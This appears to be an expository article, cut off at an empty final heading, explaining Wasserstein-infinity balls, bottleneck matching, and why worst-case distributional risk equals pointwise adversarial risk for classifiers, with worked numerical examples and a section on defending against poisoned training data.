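# Wasserstein-infinity uncertainty sets for adversarial attacks and distributionally robust learning

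## What does it mean for a distribution to lie within a Wasserstein-infinity ball?

The Wasserstein-infinity ball of radius ε around a probability distribution P is the set of all distributions that can be made from P by moving probability mass, without moving any of it farther than ε. In machine learning, P usually represents a collection of labelled data, and the ball describes the options of an adversary who can alter every input slightly before it reaches a trained model. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) also lists uses outside machine learning, including multi-stage planning and portfolio choice.

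### Classifiers, risk and the worst distribution

A classifier takes an input x, such as an image, and returns a label y. A neural classifier computes a score for each possible label and picks the label with the highest score. A loss measures how bad the result is. The zero-one loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) counts a tie for the top score as wrong. Training usually minimizes a smoother loss, such as cross-entropy, which also depends on how far apart the scores are.

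The risk of a classifier is its expected loss when inputs and labels follow a given distribution. The distribution that produces the data is unknown, so we use the empirical distribution of a sample of N labelled examples, which puts probability 1/N on each example. A classifier that mislabels 7 of 100 examples has a zero-one risk of 0.07 under the empirical distribution.

An adversarial example is a data point plus a perturbation designed to make a model err. For images, the perturbation can be too small to see. The clean distribution P is the distribution of inputs and labels before any perturbation. In training, P is the empirical distribution of the sample. Q is a candidate for the distribution after perturbation.

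Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) looks for the model whose risk is smallest under the worst distribution in some set. With θ for the model's parameters, the problem is

min over θ of sup { E_Q[loss of θ] : Q in the uncertainty set }.

Kuhn and colleagues describe DRO as a blend of two older approaches. Stochastic programming minimizes the expected loss under a single distribution, which it assumes is correct. Robust optimization guards against the worst single outcome, regardless of its probability. The main modelling choice in DRO is the uncertainty set, which many authors call the ambiguity set. Early work mostly used the set of all distributions with certain moments, as Herbert Scarf did in 1958 for a newsvendor who knows only the mean and variance of demand. But very different distributions can share the same moments, so these sets include implausible distributions even when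 there are plenty of data to rule them out. A ball around P has a radius that one can tune, down to zero, where only P is left. Defining a ball requires a distance between distributions.

### Couplings and the distance moved

If P and Q are two heaps of sand of equal weight, a coupling γ of P and Q is a plan for turning the first heap into the second. Formally, it is a joint distribution over pairs (z, z′) of clean and perturbed points whose marginals are P and Q, so the mass leaving z adds up to what P has at z, and the mass arriving at z′ adds up to what Q has there. At least one coupling always exists, because the mass at every clean point can be distributed in proportion to Q, and there are usually infinitely many.

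Let d(z, z′) be the distance between two points. For a finite order p ≥ 1, the Wasserstein distance averages the p-th power of the distance moved, under the coupling that makes this average smallest, and takes the p-th root:

W_p(P, Q) = ( inf over γ of E_γ[ d(z, z′)^p ] )^(1/p).

For p = ∞ the largest distance moved takes the place of the average:

W∞(P, Q) = inf over γ of ess sup_γ d(z, z′).

Here ess sup, the essential supremum, is the smallest number τ such that pairs with d(z, z′) > τ have probability zero under γ. It is a maximum that ignores events of probability zero. Suppose P is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, and a coupling leaves every point in place except 0.5, which it sends to 50. The essential supremum is 0, because the point 0.5 has probability zero under P. The W∞ ball around P with budget ε consists of all Q with W∞(P, Q) ≤ ε.

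A small example separates these distances. Take 100 equally weighted data points, all at 0 on a line. In one attack, every point moves to 0.1. All the mass has then moved by 0.1, and the distance is 0.1 whatever the order. In another attack, 99 points stay put and one moves to 10. The average distance moved is 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, so W1 is again 0.1. For W2 one gets √(0.01 × 100) = 1, and the largest distance is 10. (All the clean mass starts in one place, so only one coupling exists and there is nothing to optimize.)

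| Attack | W1 | W2 | W10 | W100 | W∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 points move by 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| One point moves by 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 6.31 | 9.55 | 10 |

Under W1 the two attacks are the same size. Under W∞ the attack on the single point is a hundred times larger, and its size would still be 10 if that point carried a millionth of the mass instead of a hundredth. Kuhn and colleagues note that only the largest distance matters and the amount of mass is irrelevant. An adversary with a W∞ budget of 0.1 can therefore move every point by 0.1 but cannot move any point by 10. Under a finite p, the adversary can move one input farther by moving others less.

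The two kinds of distance also pose different optimization problems. For finite p, the quantity to minimize, E_γ[d(z, z′)^p], is linear in the coupling γ, so a half-and-half mixture of two couplings has the average of their two values. For W∞, the quantity to minimize is the essential supremum of d(z, z′), which is only quasi-convex in the coupling, meaning that the value at a mixture never exceeds the larger of the two original values. Convexity fails even in a simple example. Let P and Q be the same distribution, with half the mass at 0 and half at 1. The coupling that leaves everything in place has a largest move of 0, and the coupling that swaps the two halves has a largest move of 1. Their half-and-half mixture still moves some mass a distance of 1, so its value is 1, while convexity would require at most 1/2. Quasi-convexity is still enough to ensure that the couplings that move nothing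 farther than ε form a convex set. The W∞ ball is therefore convex as well, so any mixture of two distributions in the ball is also in the ball.

### Three forms of the same condition

The statement W∞(P, Q) ≤ ε has three equivalent forms, which Pydi and Jog, in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, use side by side:

- Some coupling of P and Q moves no mass farther than ε, except with probability zero.
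- The limit of W_p(P, Q) as p grows is at most ε.
- Q(B) ≤ P(B_ε) for every Borel set B, where B_ε is B together with all points within distance ε of it.

The Borel sets are the sets that can be built from open sets by countably many unions, intersections and complements. They include practically any set anyone would write down. Kuhn and colleagues credit both the limit and the inequality for sets to Givens and Shortt (1984), *A class of Wasserstein metrics for probability distributions*, where W_p appears for every order from 1 to ∞ inclusive.

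The coupling form is almost the definition, but the definition contains an infimum, so W∞(P, Q) ≤ ε only guarantees, for each n, a coupling γ_n that moves no mass farther than ε + 1/n. Getting a single coupling that achieves ε requires a compactness argument. The couplings of P and Q form a weakly compact set, so some subsequence of the γ_n converges weakly to a coupling γ. If the γ_n in this subsequence eventually give an open set probability zero, then so does γ. For each m, the pairs farther apart than ε + 1/m form such a set. Since this holds for every m, γ gives probability zero to all pairs farther apart than ε. *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification* (2022) instead requires the support of the coupling to lie in the set of pairs with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, which is equivalent because that set is closed.

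W_p never decreases as p grows, by Jensen's inequality, and W_p ≤ W∞ for every finite p because an average of distances cannot exceed the largest of them. To prove that the limit is W∞, it remains to show that W_p does not level off at a smaller value. Suppose a share m > 0 of the mass moves by at least L. Then the p-th root of the average p-th power of the distance is at least m^(1/p) · L, which tends to L as p grows, however small m is. In the example above, m is 0.01, and m^(1/p) rises from 0.01 at p = 1 to 0.955 at p = 100. A full proof must also account for the fact that the best coupling may change with p. Kuhn and colleagues do this by taking a limit of the best couplings, much as in the previous paragraph.

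It is easy to show that every Q in the ball satisfies the inequality for sets. If no mass moved farther than ε, all the mass Q has in B came from B_ε, so P must have at least that much mass in B_ε. A single set that violates the inequality therefore proves that Q lies outside the ball. For example, when one of the hundred points has moved to 10, the set B = {10} has mass 0.01 under Q, but P has no mass in B_ε for any ε < 10.

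The converse, which is less obvious, is that if no set B shows a shortage, then a single plan works for all the mass at once. This is a case of a theorem that Volker Strassen proved in 1965. Koperberg (2022), in *Couplings and Matchings*, shows that the version for finite sets is equivalent to Hall's marriage theorem of 1935. By Hall's theorem, two groups of n points with links between them can be fully paired off along those links exactly when every subset U of one group has at least |U| neighbours in total in the other. To extend this to probabilities, one can split each point into copies of equal small weight, in proportion to its probability, and match the copies. This works directly for rational probabilities, and Koperberg handles the rest by approximation.

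*Generalized Erdős-Turán inequalities and stability of energy minimizers* (2021) proves the W∞ characterization using a weighted form of Hall's theorem. The proof treats irrational weights with special care because rounding them to rational ones, which is harmless for finite p, does not work for W∞. For example, let P have mass 1/√2 at 0 and the rest at 1. A distribution on finitely many points with rational weights can never put exactly 1/√2 near 0, so some mass must move at least 1/2, and the W∞ distance from P is therefore at least 1/2.

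For general distributions, Kuhn and colleagues use duality to show that the coupling form and the set form agree. For a fixed distance r, they assign a cost of 1 to each unit of mass moved farther than r and 0 to all other mass. This gives an ordinary transport problem, linear in the coupling, whose minimum cost equals the supremum of Q(B) − P(B_r) over all Borel sets B. The minimum cost is zero exactly when some coupling moves no mass farther than r, and the supremum is zero exactly when Q(B) ≤ P(B_r) for every B, so these two conditions are equivalent. The argument is also useful for computation because it replaces a quasi-convex problem with a family of linear ones, one for each r.

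The inequality implies the same inequality with P and Q swapped. If C is the complement of B_ε, then no point of B lies within ε of C, so applying the inequality to C gives Q(C) ≤ P(C_ε) ≤ 1 − P(B). Since Q(C) = 1 − Q(B_ε), it follows that P(B) ≤ Q(B_ε).

Authors define the expansion B_ε in two ways, either as the union of all closed balls of radius ε around points of B or as the set of all points whose distance from B is at most ε. For B = (0, 1], the first definition gives (−ε, 1 + ε], and the second adds the endpoint −ε. Both give the same W∞ distance. But Pydi and Jog point out that the union of balls around the points of a Borel set need not be a Borel set, which matters when assigning it a probability.

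### Testing whether one sample lies within ε of another

Suppose P and Q are samples of n equally weighted points, with P the clean points and Q the perturbed ones. Consider the graph that links a clean point to a perturbed point whenever their distance is at most r. Then W∞(P, Q) ≤ r exactly when this graph has a perfect matching, which pairs each clean point with a different perturbed point along a link. Couplings that split a point's mass among several points cannot achieve a smaller r. If a coupling moves mass only along links, any k clean points send their total mass of k/n to their neighbours. Each neighbour has mass 1/n, so there are at least k of them, and Hall's theorem guarantees a perfect matching.

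The distance W∞(P, Q) is then the smallest r for which a perfect matching exists. Computational geometers call this the bottleneck distance and define it the same way, for instance in *Geometric Matching and Bottleneck Problems* (2023). It must equal one of the n² pairwise distances. *Tensor Algebra Toolkit for Folded Mixture Models* (2025) gives the standard method, which is to sort these distances and run a binary search over them, checking each candidate r with the Hopcroft–Karp algorithm in time of order n^2.5. With 1,000 points on each side, there are a million distances, so the search takes about 20 checks.

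Hopcroft–Karp starts from a partial matching and looks for augmenting paths. An augmenting path begins and ends at unmatched points and alternates between links outside and inside the matching, so swapping the two kinds along the path adds one pair. By Berge's theorem, a matching is as large as possible once no augmenting path remains. *The Kinetic Hourglass Data Structure for Computing the Bottleneck Distance* (2025) reviews both the theorem and the algorithm. For points in the plane with Euclidean distance, faster methods run in time only slightly above n^(4/3), according to *Geometric Matching and Bottleneck Problems*.

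Take clean points at 0, 0.2 and 1, and perturbed points at 0.1, 0.9 and 1.1. Every point has some point of the other sample at distance 0.1, which might suggest that the samples are 0.1 apart. But at r = 0.1 the clean points 0 and 0.2 are both linked only to the perturbed point 0.1, and one of them must go without a partner. The next distance on the sorted list is 0.7, and there the pairing 0 with 0.1, 0.2 with 0.9 and 1 with 1.1 succeeds. So W∞ is 0.7. The inequality for sets detects the same obstacle: B = {0.9, 1.1} has mass 2/3 under Q, while P has only 1/3 within 0.1 of B. (The misleading value 0.1 is the Hausdorff distance, which ignores how many points compete for the same neighbour.)

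Samples of different sizes, or with unequal weights, need a coupling that splits points, and Koperberg notes that any method for computing maximal flows in a network will find one. Bansil and Kitagawa (2020), in *W∞-transport with discrete target as a combinatorial matching problem*, extend the idea to the case where only one of the two distributions is supported on finitely many points. They group the points of the other distribution into cells by which of the N target points lie within r, then match the mass of the cells to the mass of the targets. Repeatedly halving the interval of possible r approximates W∞ to any tolerance. There can be as many as 2^N cells, so the method is better suited to small N.

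### Fixed labels and divisible mass

So far a point z has been a bare location. In classification it is a pair (x, y), and an adversary who could rewrite labels would ruin any classifier without touching an input. The usual remedy is a distance that makes relabelling infinitely expensive:

d((x, y), (x′, y′)) = ‖x − x′‖ if y = y′, and +∞ otherwise.

Le and colleagues use this distance, as do Bai, He and colleagues (2025) in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*. If a coupling moves any mass from one label to another, the largest distance moved and every average distance are infinite, so that coupling cannot place Q in a ball of finite radius. Every Q in the ball therefore has the same label proportions as P. For example, if P is 60% cats and 40% dogs, so is Q.

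In the matching test, the rule removes all links between points with different labels, so one can run the test on each class separately and take the largest result. Pydi and Jog, who study two classes, separate them from the start, with one distribution of inputs for each label and a W∞ ball of radius ε around each. This also avoids a technical problem, because the theorems above assume a finite and continuous distance, and d is finite and continuous within a single class. The rule relies on the assumption that a perturbation within budget leaves the true label unchanged. That is reasonable for faint changes to a photograph, but it fails when ε is large enough to turn a handwritten 3 into an 8 that still counts as a 3.

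The mass at a single point, however, may split. Let P have all its mass on one example at 0. The distribution with half its mass at −ε and half at +ε is in the ball, although no function turns P into it, because a function would send 0 to only one new input. Pydi and Jog contrast the W∞ adversary, who perturbs at random, with one who applies a fixed map.

The ball around a finite sample therefore contains many distributions besides other samples of the same size. For example, it contains the distribution that spreads each example's probability uniformly over all points within ε of it. It does not contain the sample plus Gaussian noise, however small the variance, because Gaussian noise has a positive probability of moving an example farther than any fixed distance, which makes the W∞ distance infinite.

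Splitting the mass at a point matters less when no single point of P has positive probability. Bansil and Kitagawa prove that if a coupling carries such a P to a distribution on finitely many points without moving any mass farther than r, an ordinary map can produce the same distribution within the same limit. Splitting also doesn't raise the worst-case loss over a W∞ ball, because the most damaging destination for part of the mass at a point is equally damaging for the rest.

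### Neither the ℓ∞ norm nor a distance between two images

The ∞ in W∞ has a different meaning from the ∞ in the ℓ∞ norm, which measures a change to an input by its largest change in any one coordinate. A norm combines the changes to one input's coordinates into a single distance, while the order p of the Wasserstein distance determines how to combine the distances moved by different parts of the mass. Suppose an attack changes two pixels of one image by 0.03 and 0.04 and leaves every other image alone. The image moves by 0.04 in the ℓ∞ norm and by 0.05 in the Euclidean norm. If no other coupling gives a smaller value, W∞ is 0.04 when distances are measured in the ℓ∞ norm and 0.05 when they are measured in the Euclidean norm.

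A Wasserstein distance of any order p can be combined with any norm on the inputs. Bai and colleagues, for example, run their experiments with W2 over the data and ℓ∞ on the images, with a budget of 8/255. In their framework, p = ∞ gives the usual pointwise attack, in which every input has the same perturbation limit.

"Wasserstein attack" has a different meaning in a separate line of work. Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, treat a single image as a distribution of pixel mass and limit the transport cost of moving that mass within the image. In their six-pixel illustration, shifting the picture one pixel to the right is a small change by this measure, because each bit of mass travels one step, but a maximal change in ℓ∞. Turning every pixel slightly greyer is a small change in ℓ∞ but a large one by this measure, because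 mass has to travel halfway across the image.

A radius of 0.1 is equivalent to moving 10% of an image's mass by one pixel. At that radius, the 2019 attack by Wong and colleagues cut a standard classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, from 94.7% to 3%. The original definition required images to have the same total mass, and *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* (2020) extended it to all images of the same dimensions. Wong and colleagues distinguish their attack, which perturbs each example, from earlier work that uses a Wasserstein distance to perturb the data distribution.

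The two uses are compatible, because the pixel-mass distance between images can serve as the d in the definition of W∞. The resulting ball describes an adversary who may rearrange the pixels of every image, as long as each perturbed image stays within distance ε of the original. Transport then occurs at two levels: pixel mass moves within each image, and probability mass moves from clean images to perturbed ones. Only the second level makes the set a W∞ ball.

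## Why is attacking every input separately the same as attacking the distribution?

For a fixed model, the largest expected loss over the W∞ ball of radius ε around P equals the average, over the clean data, of the largest loss within ε of each point. Most attacks on a trained model search for these worst points one input at a time. An adversary with a W∞ budget may replace P by any distribution in the ball, including ones that split the mass at a point or perturb inputs at random, but these extra options cannot raise the expected loss above what attacking each input separately can achieve.

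To state this exactly, let ℓ(z) be the loss of a fixed model at the labelled example z, and define

ℓ_ε(z) = sup { ℓ(z′) : d(z, z′) ≤ ε }.

Kuhn and colleagues call ℓ_ε the adversarial loss. Its expectation under P is the adversarial risk, and the identity is

sup { E_Q[ℓ] : W∞(P, Q) ≤ ε } = E_P[ℓ_ε].

The adversary chooses a whole distribution on the left, while a pointwise attack on the right perturbs each input separately. Since d is infinite between points with different labels, z′ always has the same label as z.

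### The proof

To see that the left side cannot exceed the right, take any Q in the ball. Some coupling γ of P and Q moves no mass farther than ε. So for almost every pair (z, z′) under γ, the point z′ is among the candidates in the supremum that defines ℓ_ε(z), and hence ℓ(z′) ≤ ℓ_ε(z). Taking expectations gives

E_Q[ℓ] = E_γ[ℓ(z′)] ≤ E_γ[ℓ_ε(z)] = E_P[ℓ_ε].

The two equalities hold because z′ has distribution Q and z has distribution P. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) states this half as a lemma for every Borel function, so the loss need not be continuous.

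For the other direction, we need only one distribution in the ball whose expected loss equals the adversarial risk. Let ψ(z) be a point within ε of z where the loss is largest. Replacing every clean point z with ψ(z) turns P into its pushforward under ψ, the distribution Q* with Q*(B) = P(ψ(z) ∈ B) for every Borel set B. The pairs (z, ψ(z)) form a coupling of P and Q* that moves no point farther than ε, so Q* is in the ball. Its expected loss is E_P[ℓ(ψ(z))] = E_P[ℓ_ε], which proves the identity and shows that Q* is a worst-case distribution.

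The second half assumes that a worst point exists near every z and that ψ is measurable. If ψ were not measurable, the probability P(ψ(z) ∈ B) might not be defined. If the loss does not attain its supremum near some z, one can choose a nearby point whose loss is within δ of the supremum. The expected loss under the resulting distribution is then at most δ below the adversarial risk. Letting δ go to zero gives the same identity, although a worst distribution may not exist.

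### Four points on a line

Let P put probability 1/4 on each of the inputs 0.1, 0.4, 0.9 and 2.0, all with a positive label. The classifier uses x as its score and predicts "positive" when x > 0. The zero-one loss counts errors, including a tie at 0. The hinge loss max(0, 1 − x) is a surrogate that also penalizes correct answers with a score below 1. An attack can move each input by up to the budget ε = 0.5. Neither loss increases with x, so moving every input 0.5 to the left is a worst-case attack for both.

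| Clean input | Worst point | Error before | Error after | Hinge loss before | Hinge loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.4 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| 0.4 | −0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 2.0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.775 |

The worst-case error is 0.5, and the mean hinge loss rises from 0.4 to 0.775. By the identity, no distribution within W∞ distance 0.5 of P gives a higher error or mean hinge loss. We can check the bound on the error with the inequality for sets from the previous section. The errors lie in B = (−∞, 0], and any Q in the ball satisfies Q(B) ≤ P(B_ε) = P((−∞, 0.5]) = 1/2.

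For any zero-one loss, the identity means that some Q in the ball attains equality in the inequality for sets. The inequality also gives a second proof of the upper bound for every nonnegative loss. Pydi and Jog show that the points with ℓ_ε(z) > t are exactly those within ε of some point whose loss exceeds t. The inequality for sets then gives Q(ℓ > t) ≤ P(ℓ_ε > t) for every t, and integrating both sides over t from 0 to infinity gives E_Q[ℓ] ≤ E_P[ℓ_ε].

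The worst distribution is usually not unique. With the hinge loss, the input 2.0 can move anywhere between 1.5 and 2.5 without changing the result. With the zero-one loss, an attacker could also leave 0.9 and 2.0 alone and move 0.1 and 0.4 just far enough to reach 0.

### What the conditions are for

Kuhn and colleagues prove the identity when the data space is a compact subset of ℝ^d, the loss is upper semicontinuous and E_P[ℓ] is greater than −∞. Because they measure distance with a norm, the case of fixed labels requires applying the result to each class separately and then averaging over the classes.

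Upper semicontinuity means that the loss cannot stay above ℓ(z) by a fixed amount as one approaches a point z. The loss therefore has a maximum on every closed ball of the compact space, and a Borel function ψ can map each input to a maximizer in its ball. Without upper semicontinuity, the loss may have no maximum on a ball. For example, let the loss be x for x < 1 and 0 for x ≥ 1. For an input at 0.8 with ε = 0.5, the supremum is 1, but no allowed point has loss 1. The identity still holds in this example, which one can show by taking the limit in δ.

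Compactness and upper semicontinuity give the loss a finite upper bound, so the adversarial risk cannot be +∞. The condition on E_P[ℓ] rules out a loss that is infinitely negative on average. The usual classification losses satisfy this condition automatically because they are nonnegative.

These conditions are mild for image classifiers. Pixel values are bounded, and cross-entropy is continuous whenever the network's scores are. The zero-one loss is upper semicontinuous if ties count as errors, because the set of misclassified inputs is then closed. If ties count as correct, this set is open and the loss is not upper semicontinuous. A worst point still exists near every input, because a loss with only two values always attains its supremum.

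Kuhn and colleagues prove the upper bound by duality instead of with a coupling. They let the adversary move mass any distance, but charge a fine λ for each unit of mass that moves farther than ε. A distribution in the ball incurs no fine, so for every λ ≥ 0 the value

E_P[ sup over z′ of ( ℓ(z′) − λ · 1{d(z, z′) > ε} ) ]

is an upper bound on the worst expected loss. Suppose the inputs in the four-point example must lie between −1 and 3, where the hinge loss is at most 2. With no fine, every input moves to −1 and the bound is 2. With λ = 1, a move to −1 yields 2 − 1 = 1, which is still better for the adversary than staying within budget at 0.9 and 2.0, and the bound is (1.4 + 1.1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 1.125. With λ = 2, no move beyond the budget pays, and the bound is 0.775, exactly the adversarial risk.

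Zhang, Yang and Gao (2022), in *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, reduce the conditions to what they call the interchangeability principle. A function φ(z, z′) satisfies it if sup over z′ of φ(z, z′) is measurable in z and

E_P[ sup over z′ of φ(z, z′) ] = sup over γ of E_γ[φ(z, z′)],

where γ ranges over all joint distributions whose first marginal is P. For Wasserstein distances of finite order, they show that the usual dual formula holds at every positive radius exactly when the relevant functions φ satisfy this principle, and they extend their approach to W∞. Setting φ(z, z′) to ℓ(z′) when d(z, z′) ≤ ε and to −∞ otherwise turns the equation into the identity itself. The only joint distributions that matter on the right are then those that move no mass farther than ε. What the identity needs, in other words, is that choosing the worst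 point for each input and then averaging gives the same value as choosing one joint distribution for all inputs.

### Two papers from 2017

Gao, Chen and Kleywegt (2017), in *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning*, state the identity for the empirical distribution of n sample points ẑ₁, …, ẑₙ. The worst expected loss over the W∞ ball is the supremum of (1/n) Σ ℓ(zᵢ) over all points z₁, …, zₙ with ‖zᵢ − ẑᵢ‖ ≤ ε. There is no measurability problem because there are only n points to choose. They do not require a compact space, but they assume that the loss grows no faster than some power of the distance from a fixed point. The paper is mainly about the link between Wasserstein DRO of finite order and regularization. The W∞ case is half of a preliminary lemma, and for its proof they cite a related paper by Gao and Kleywegt.

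In *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training*, a workshop paper from the same year, Staib and Jegelka prove, as their main theoretical result, that for every p from 1 to ∞, the adversarial risk is at most the worst expected loss over the W_p ball of the same radius, with equality at p = ∞. To prove the inequality, they apply the map ψ, which sends each input to a worst point within ε, so the resulting distribution lies in the W_p ball for every p. For equality at p = ∞, they argue that no point may move farther than ε in the W_∞ ball and that "there is no reason to split mass". They assume without proof that a worst point exists and that ψ is measurable.

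Kuhn and colleagues credit Gao and two colleagues with the result for discrete distributions in 2017 and its extension to general distributions in 2024. However, Pydi and Jog had already proved it by January 2022 for arbitrary probability distributions on Polish spaces (complete, separable metric spaces such as ℝ^d). Their proof covers all nonnegative Borel losses and some more general ones.

### Why a random attack gains nothing

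An attacker who perturbs an input at random spreads the input's mass over several points within ε of it. The expected loss is then an average of the losses at those points, which cannot exceed the largest of them. In the four-point example, suppose the attacker tosses a coin to move the input at 0.4 to either −0.1 or 0.9. The probability of an error is 1/2, and the expected hinge loss is (1.1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.6. Always moving the input to −0.1 raises the probability of an error to 1 and the hinge loss to 1.1.

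The attacker doesn't gain anything by coordinating the perturbations of different inputs either. The expected loss is a sum of contributions from each input, and the W∞ budget limits each input's perturbation separately. If the attacker leaves the input 2.0 where it is, it can't use that input's unused budget to push 0.9 past the threshold.

For a fixed model, an attacker who can choose any distribution in a W∞ ball is no more powerful than one who perturbs each input separately, so the accuracy under the worst distribution equals the robust accuracy. Measurements of the two will agree if the attacks find the true worst points. The identity also holds for every value of the parameters θ, so minimizing either side over θ is the same problem. Adversarial training, which minimizes the average loss on perturbed examples, is therefore DRO over a W∞ ball if it solves the inner maximization exactly,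 which it usually does not do for neural networks.

All this assumes that the classifier is fixed. If the attacker must choose a distribution first and the classifier is then chosen in response, splitting mass can help the attacker.

### Four definitions of adversarial risk

Pydi and Jog compare four definitions of adversarial risk from the literature for classifiers with two labels. Let A be the set of inputs that the classifier labels 1, so an input with true label 0 is misclassified when it is in A. Let A⊕ε and A^ε be the two expansions of A from the previous section, where A⊕ε is the union of balls and A^ε is the set of points at distance at most ε from A. Let P₀ and P₁ be the distributions of inputs with labels 0 and 1, and let π₀ and π₁ be the shares of the two labels.

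The set expansion definition gives the adversarial risk as π₀P₀(A⊕ε) + π₁P₁(Aᶜ⊕ε), where Aᶜ is the complement of A. This is the expected worst-case zero-one loss, because an attacker can push an input into A exactly when some point of A lies within ε of it. The other definitions use the closed expansion A^ε, maps that move the inputs, or W∞ balls around P₀ and P₁.

| Definition | What the adversary does | Moves beyond ε | Where it is well defined |
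|---|---|---|---|
| Set expansion | Moves an input to any point within ε | Never | For Borel A after completing P₀ and P₁; in ℝ^d also for Lebesgue measurable A |
| Closed expansion | Moves an input into A if its distance from A is at most ε | Possible, by an arbitrarily small amount | For every measurable A |
| Transport maps | Applies one fixed map to each class | Never | For measurable maps |
| W∞ ball | Replaces each class's distribution, possibly at random | Only with probability zero | Always |

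The set expansion definition can fail because A⊕ε need not be a Borel set, and a probability defined only on Borel sets then gives it no value. Pydi and Jog construct an example in three dimensions with Euclidean distance. They start from a Borel set S in the square [−ε, ε]² whose projection onto the first axis is not Borel. They then bend the square into half of a cylinder of radius ε around that axis by sending (x₁, x₂) to (x₁, x₂, √(ε² − x₂²)). Each point of the bent square lies at distance exactly ε from the point of the axis with the same first coordinate, and farther from every other point of the axis. If A is the bent copy of S, the part of A⊕ε on the axis is therefore exactly the projection of S, which is not Borel, so A⊕ε is not Borel either.

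The standard fix is to complete the probability by also assigning probability zero to every subset of a Borel set of probability zero. Pydi and Jog show that A⊕ε is always an analytic set, meaning a continuous image of a Borel set, and analytic sets have a well-defined probability after completion. Completion also works for other losses. Frank notes that ℓ_ε is measurable with respect to the completion of any Borel measure whenever ℓ is a Borel function. The problem never arises for a finite sample, but Pydi and Jog report that neglecting it has led to incorrect proofs in some theoretical work.

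The closed expansion A^ε avoids the problem because it is a closed set, but it can count errors that no attacker within budget could cause. Suppose that in the four-point example ties now count as correct and ε = 0.4. The error region is then (−∞, 0). An attacker can move the input 0.4 to 0 but not to a negative number, so only the input 0.1 can become an error and the adversarial risk is 0.25. But the distance from 0.4 to the error region is exactly 0.4, so the closed expansion also counts that input and gives 0.5.

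This discrepancy disappears when the inputs have a density in ℝ^d. The two expansions can differ only at points whose distance from A is exactly ε, and Pydi and Jog prove that the set of such points has zero volume. A short step from any of these points towards A reaches a ball of points that are all closer to A than ε. The set therefore has holes at every small scale, each taking up a fixed share of its surroundings, and a set with such holes has zero volume.

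The definitions based on set expansion, transport maps and W∞ balls agree for the zero-one loss and every Borel set A, and some map always attains the worst case. In ℝ^d, set expansion and W∞ balls also agree for every Lebesgue measurable A, but the proof of that extension does not produce a map. Pydi and Jog also consider random rules that assign each input a distribution over perturbed inputs. Every map is such a rule and every rule gives a coupling, so the risk under random rules is at least the risk under maps and at most the risk over W∞ balls. The identity makes all three risks equal for upper semicontinuous losses.

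All four definitions treat the original label as correct after the perturbation. Even the classifier with the fewest errors on clean data can therefore have a positive adversarial risk, for instance when inputs from the two classes are so close that a perturbation can turn an input of one class into an input of the other.

### Poisoned training data

The identity is also useful when the attack comes before training. In a delusive attack, the attacker slightly perturbs the training inputs but leaves their labels correct, so that a model trained on them does badly on clean data. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2021) represents the attacker's options as a W∞ ball of radius ε around the clean distribution P. The defender sees only the poisoned distribution P̂ but wants a low natural risk, which is the expected loss on P.

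W∞ is symmetric, as the previous section showed, so the clean distribution is one of the candidates in the ball around the poisoned one. For every classifier, this gives

natural risk on P ≤ worst risk over the W∞ ball around P̂ = adversarial risk on P̂.

The equality follows from applying the identity to P̂ instead of P. Adversarial training on the poisoned data therefore minimizes an upper bound on the risk under the clean distribution, and the defender does not need to know which inputs the attacker changed.

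Suppose the attacker shifts the four inputs up by 0.5, to 0.6, 0.9, 1.4 and 2.5, and a model trained on these and some negative examples learns a threshold of 0.5. The model classifies all four poisoned inputs correctly, but two of the four originals, 0.1 and 0.4, are below the threshold, so the natural risk on the originals is 0.5. The adversarial risk on the poisoned inputs with ε = 0.5 is also 0.5, so a defender who measured it would have noticed the problem.

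Tao and colleagues point out that the bound depends on the defender's budget. With a budget of 0.2, only the poisoned input 0.6 can cross the threshold. The adversarial risk is then 0.25, which is below the true natural risk, so the guarantee fails. With a budget of 1, three of the four inputs can cross, and the bound of 0.75 is valid but loose.

Tao and colleagues also study a model in which ordinary training on poisoned data fails badly. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input has one informative coordinate with mean y and d weak coordinates with mean yη, where η is small. All coordinates have independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 2η can shift the mean of every weak coordinate to −yη. With σ = 1, η = 0.01 and d = 30,000, the best classifier for the clean data combines evidence from all coordinates and is right 97.7%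 of the time on that data. The best classifier for the poisoned data gives the weak coordinates weights of the wrong sign, so it is right only 15.9% of the time on clean data.

The best linear classifier against further perturbations of up to 2η on the poisoned data uses only the informative coordinate, because an adversary could reverse the means of the weak coordinates again. It is right 84.1% of the time on clean data.

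## What are the best classifier and the best attack against each other?

For two equally likely classes, the lowest adversarial risk any classifier can reach depends on how much of one class can be paired with inputs of the other class at most 2ε away. The previous section fixed the classifier and looked for the worst distribution. If the learner chooses the classifier and the attacker chooses the distribution, they play a zero-sum game.

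As before, let P₀ and P₁ be the clean distributions of inputs with labels 0 and 1, each label making up half the data. The learner picks a region A and labels the inputs in A as 1 and all others as 0. The attacker picks a distribution Q₀ from the W∞ ball of radius ε around P₀ and a distribution Q₁ from the ball around P₁. The error is

r(A, Q₀, Q₁) = ½ Q₀(A) + ½ Q₁(Aᶜ).

The learner wants to minimize the error and the attacker wants to maximize it. If the learner moves first, the outcome is the lowest adversarial risk over all regions. If the attacker moves first, the learner can adapt to the attack, so the error is the same or lower. A pure equilibrium is a region and a pair of distributions where neither side gains by changing only its own choice. "Pure" means that neither side randomizes its strategy, although Q₀ and Q₁ may split the mass at a point.

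### Pairing one class with the other

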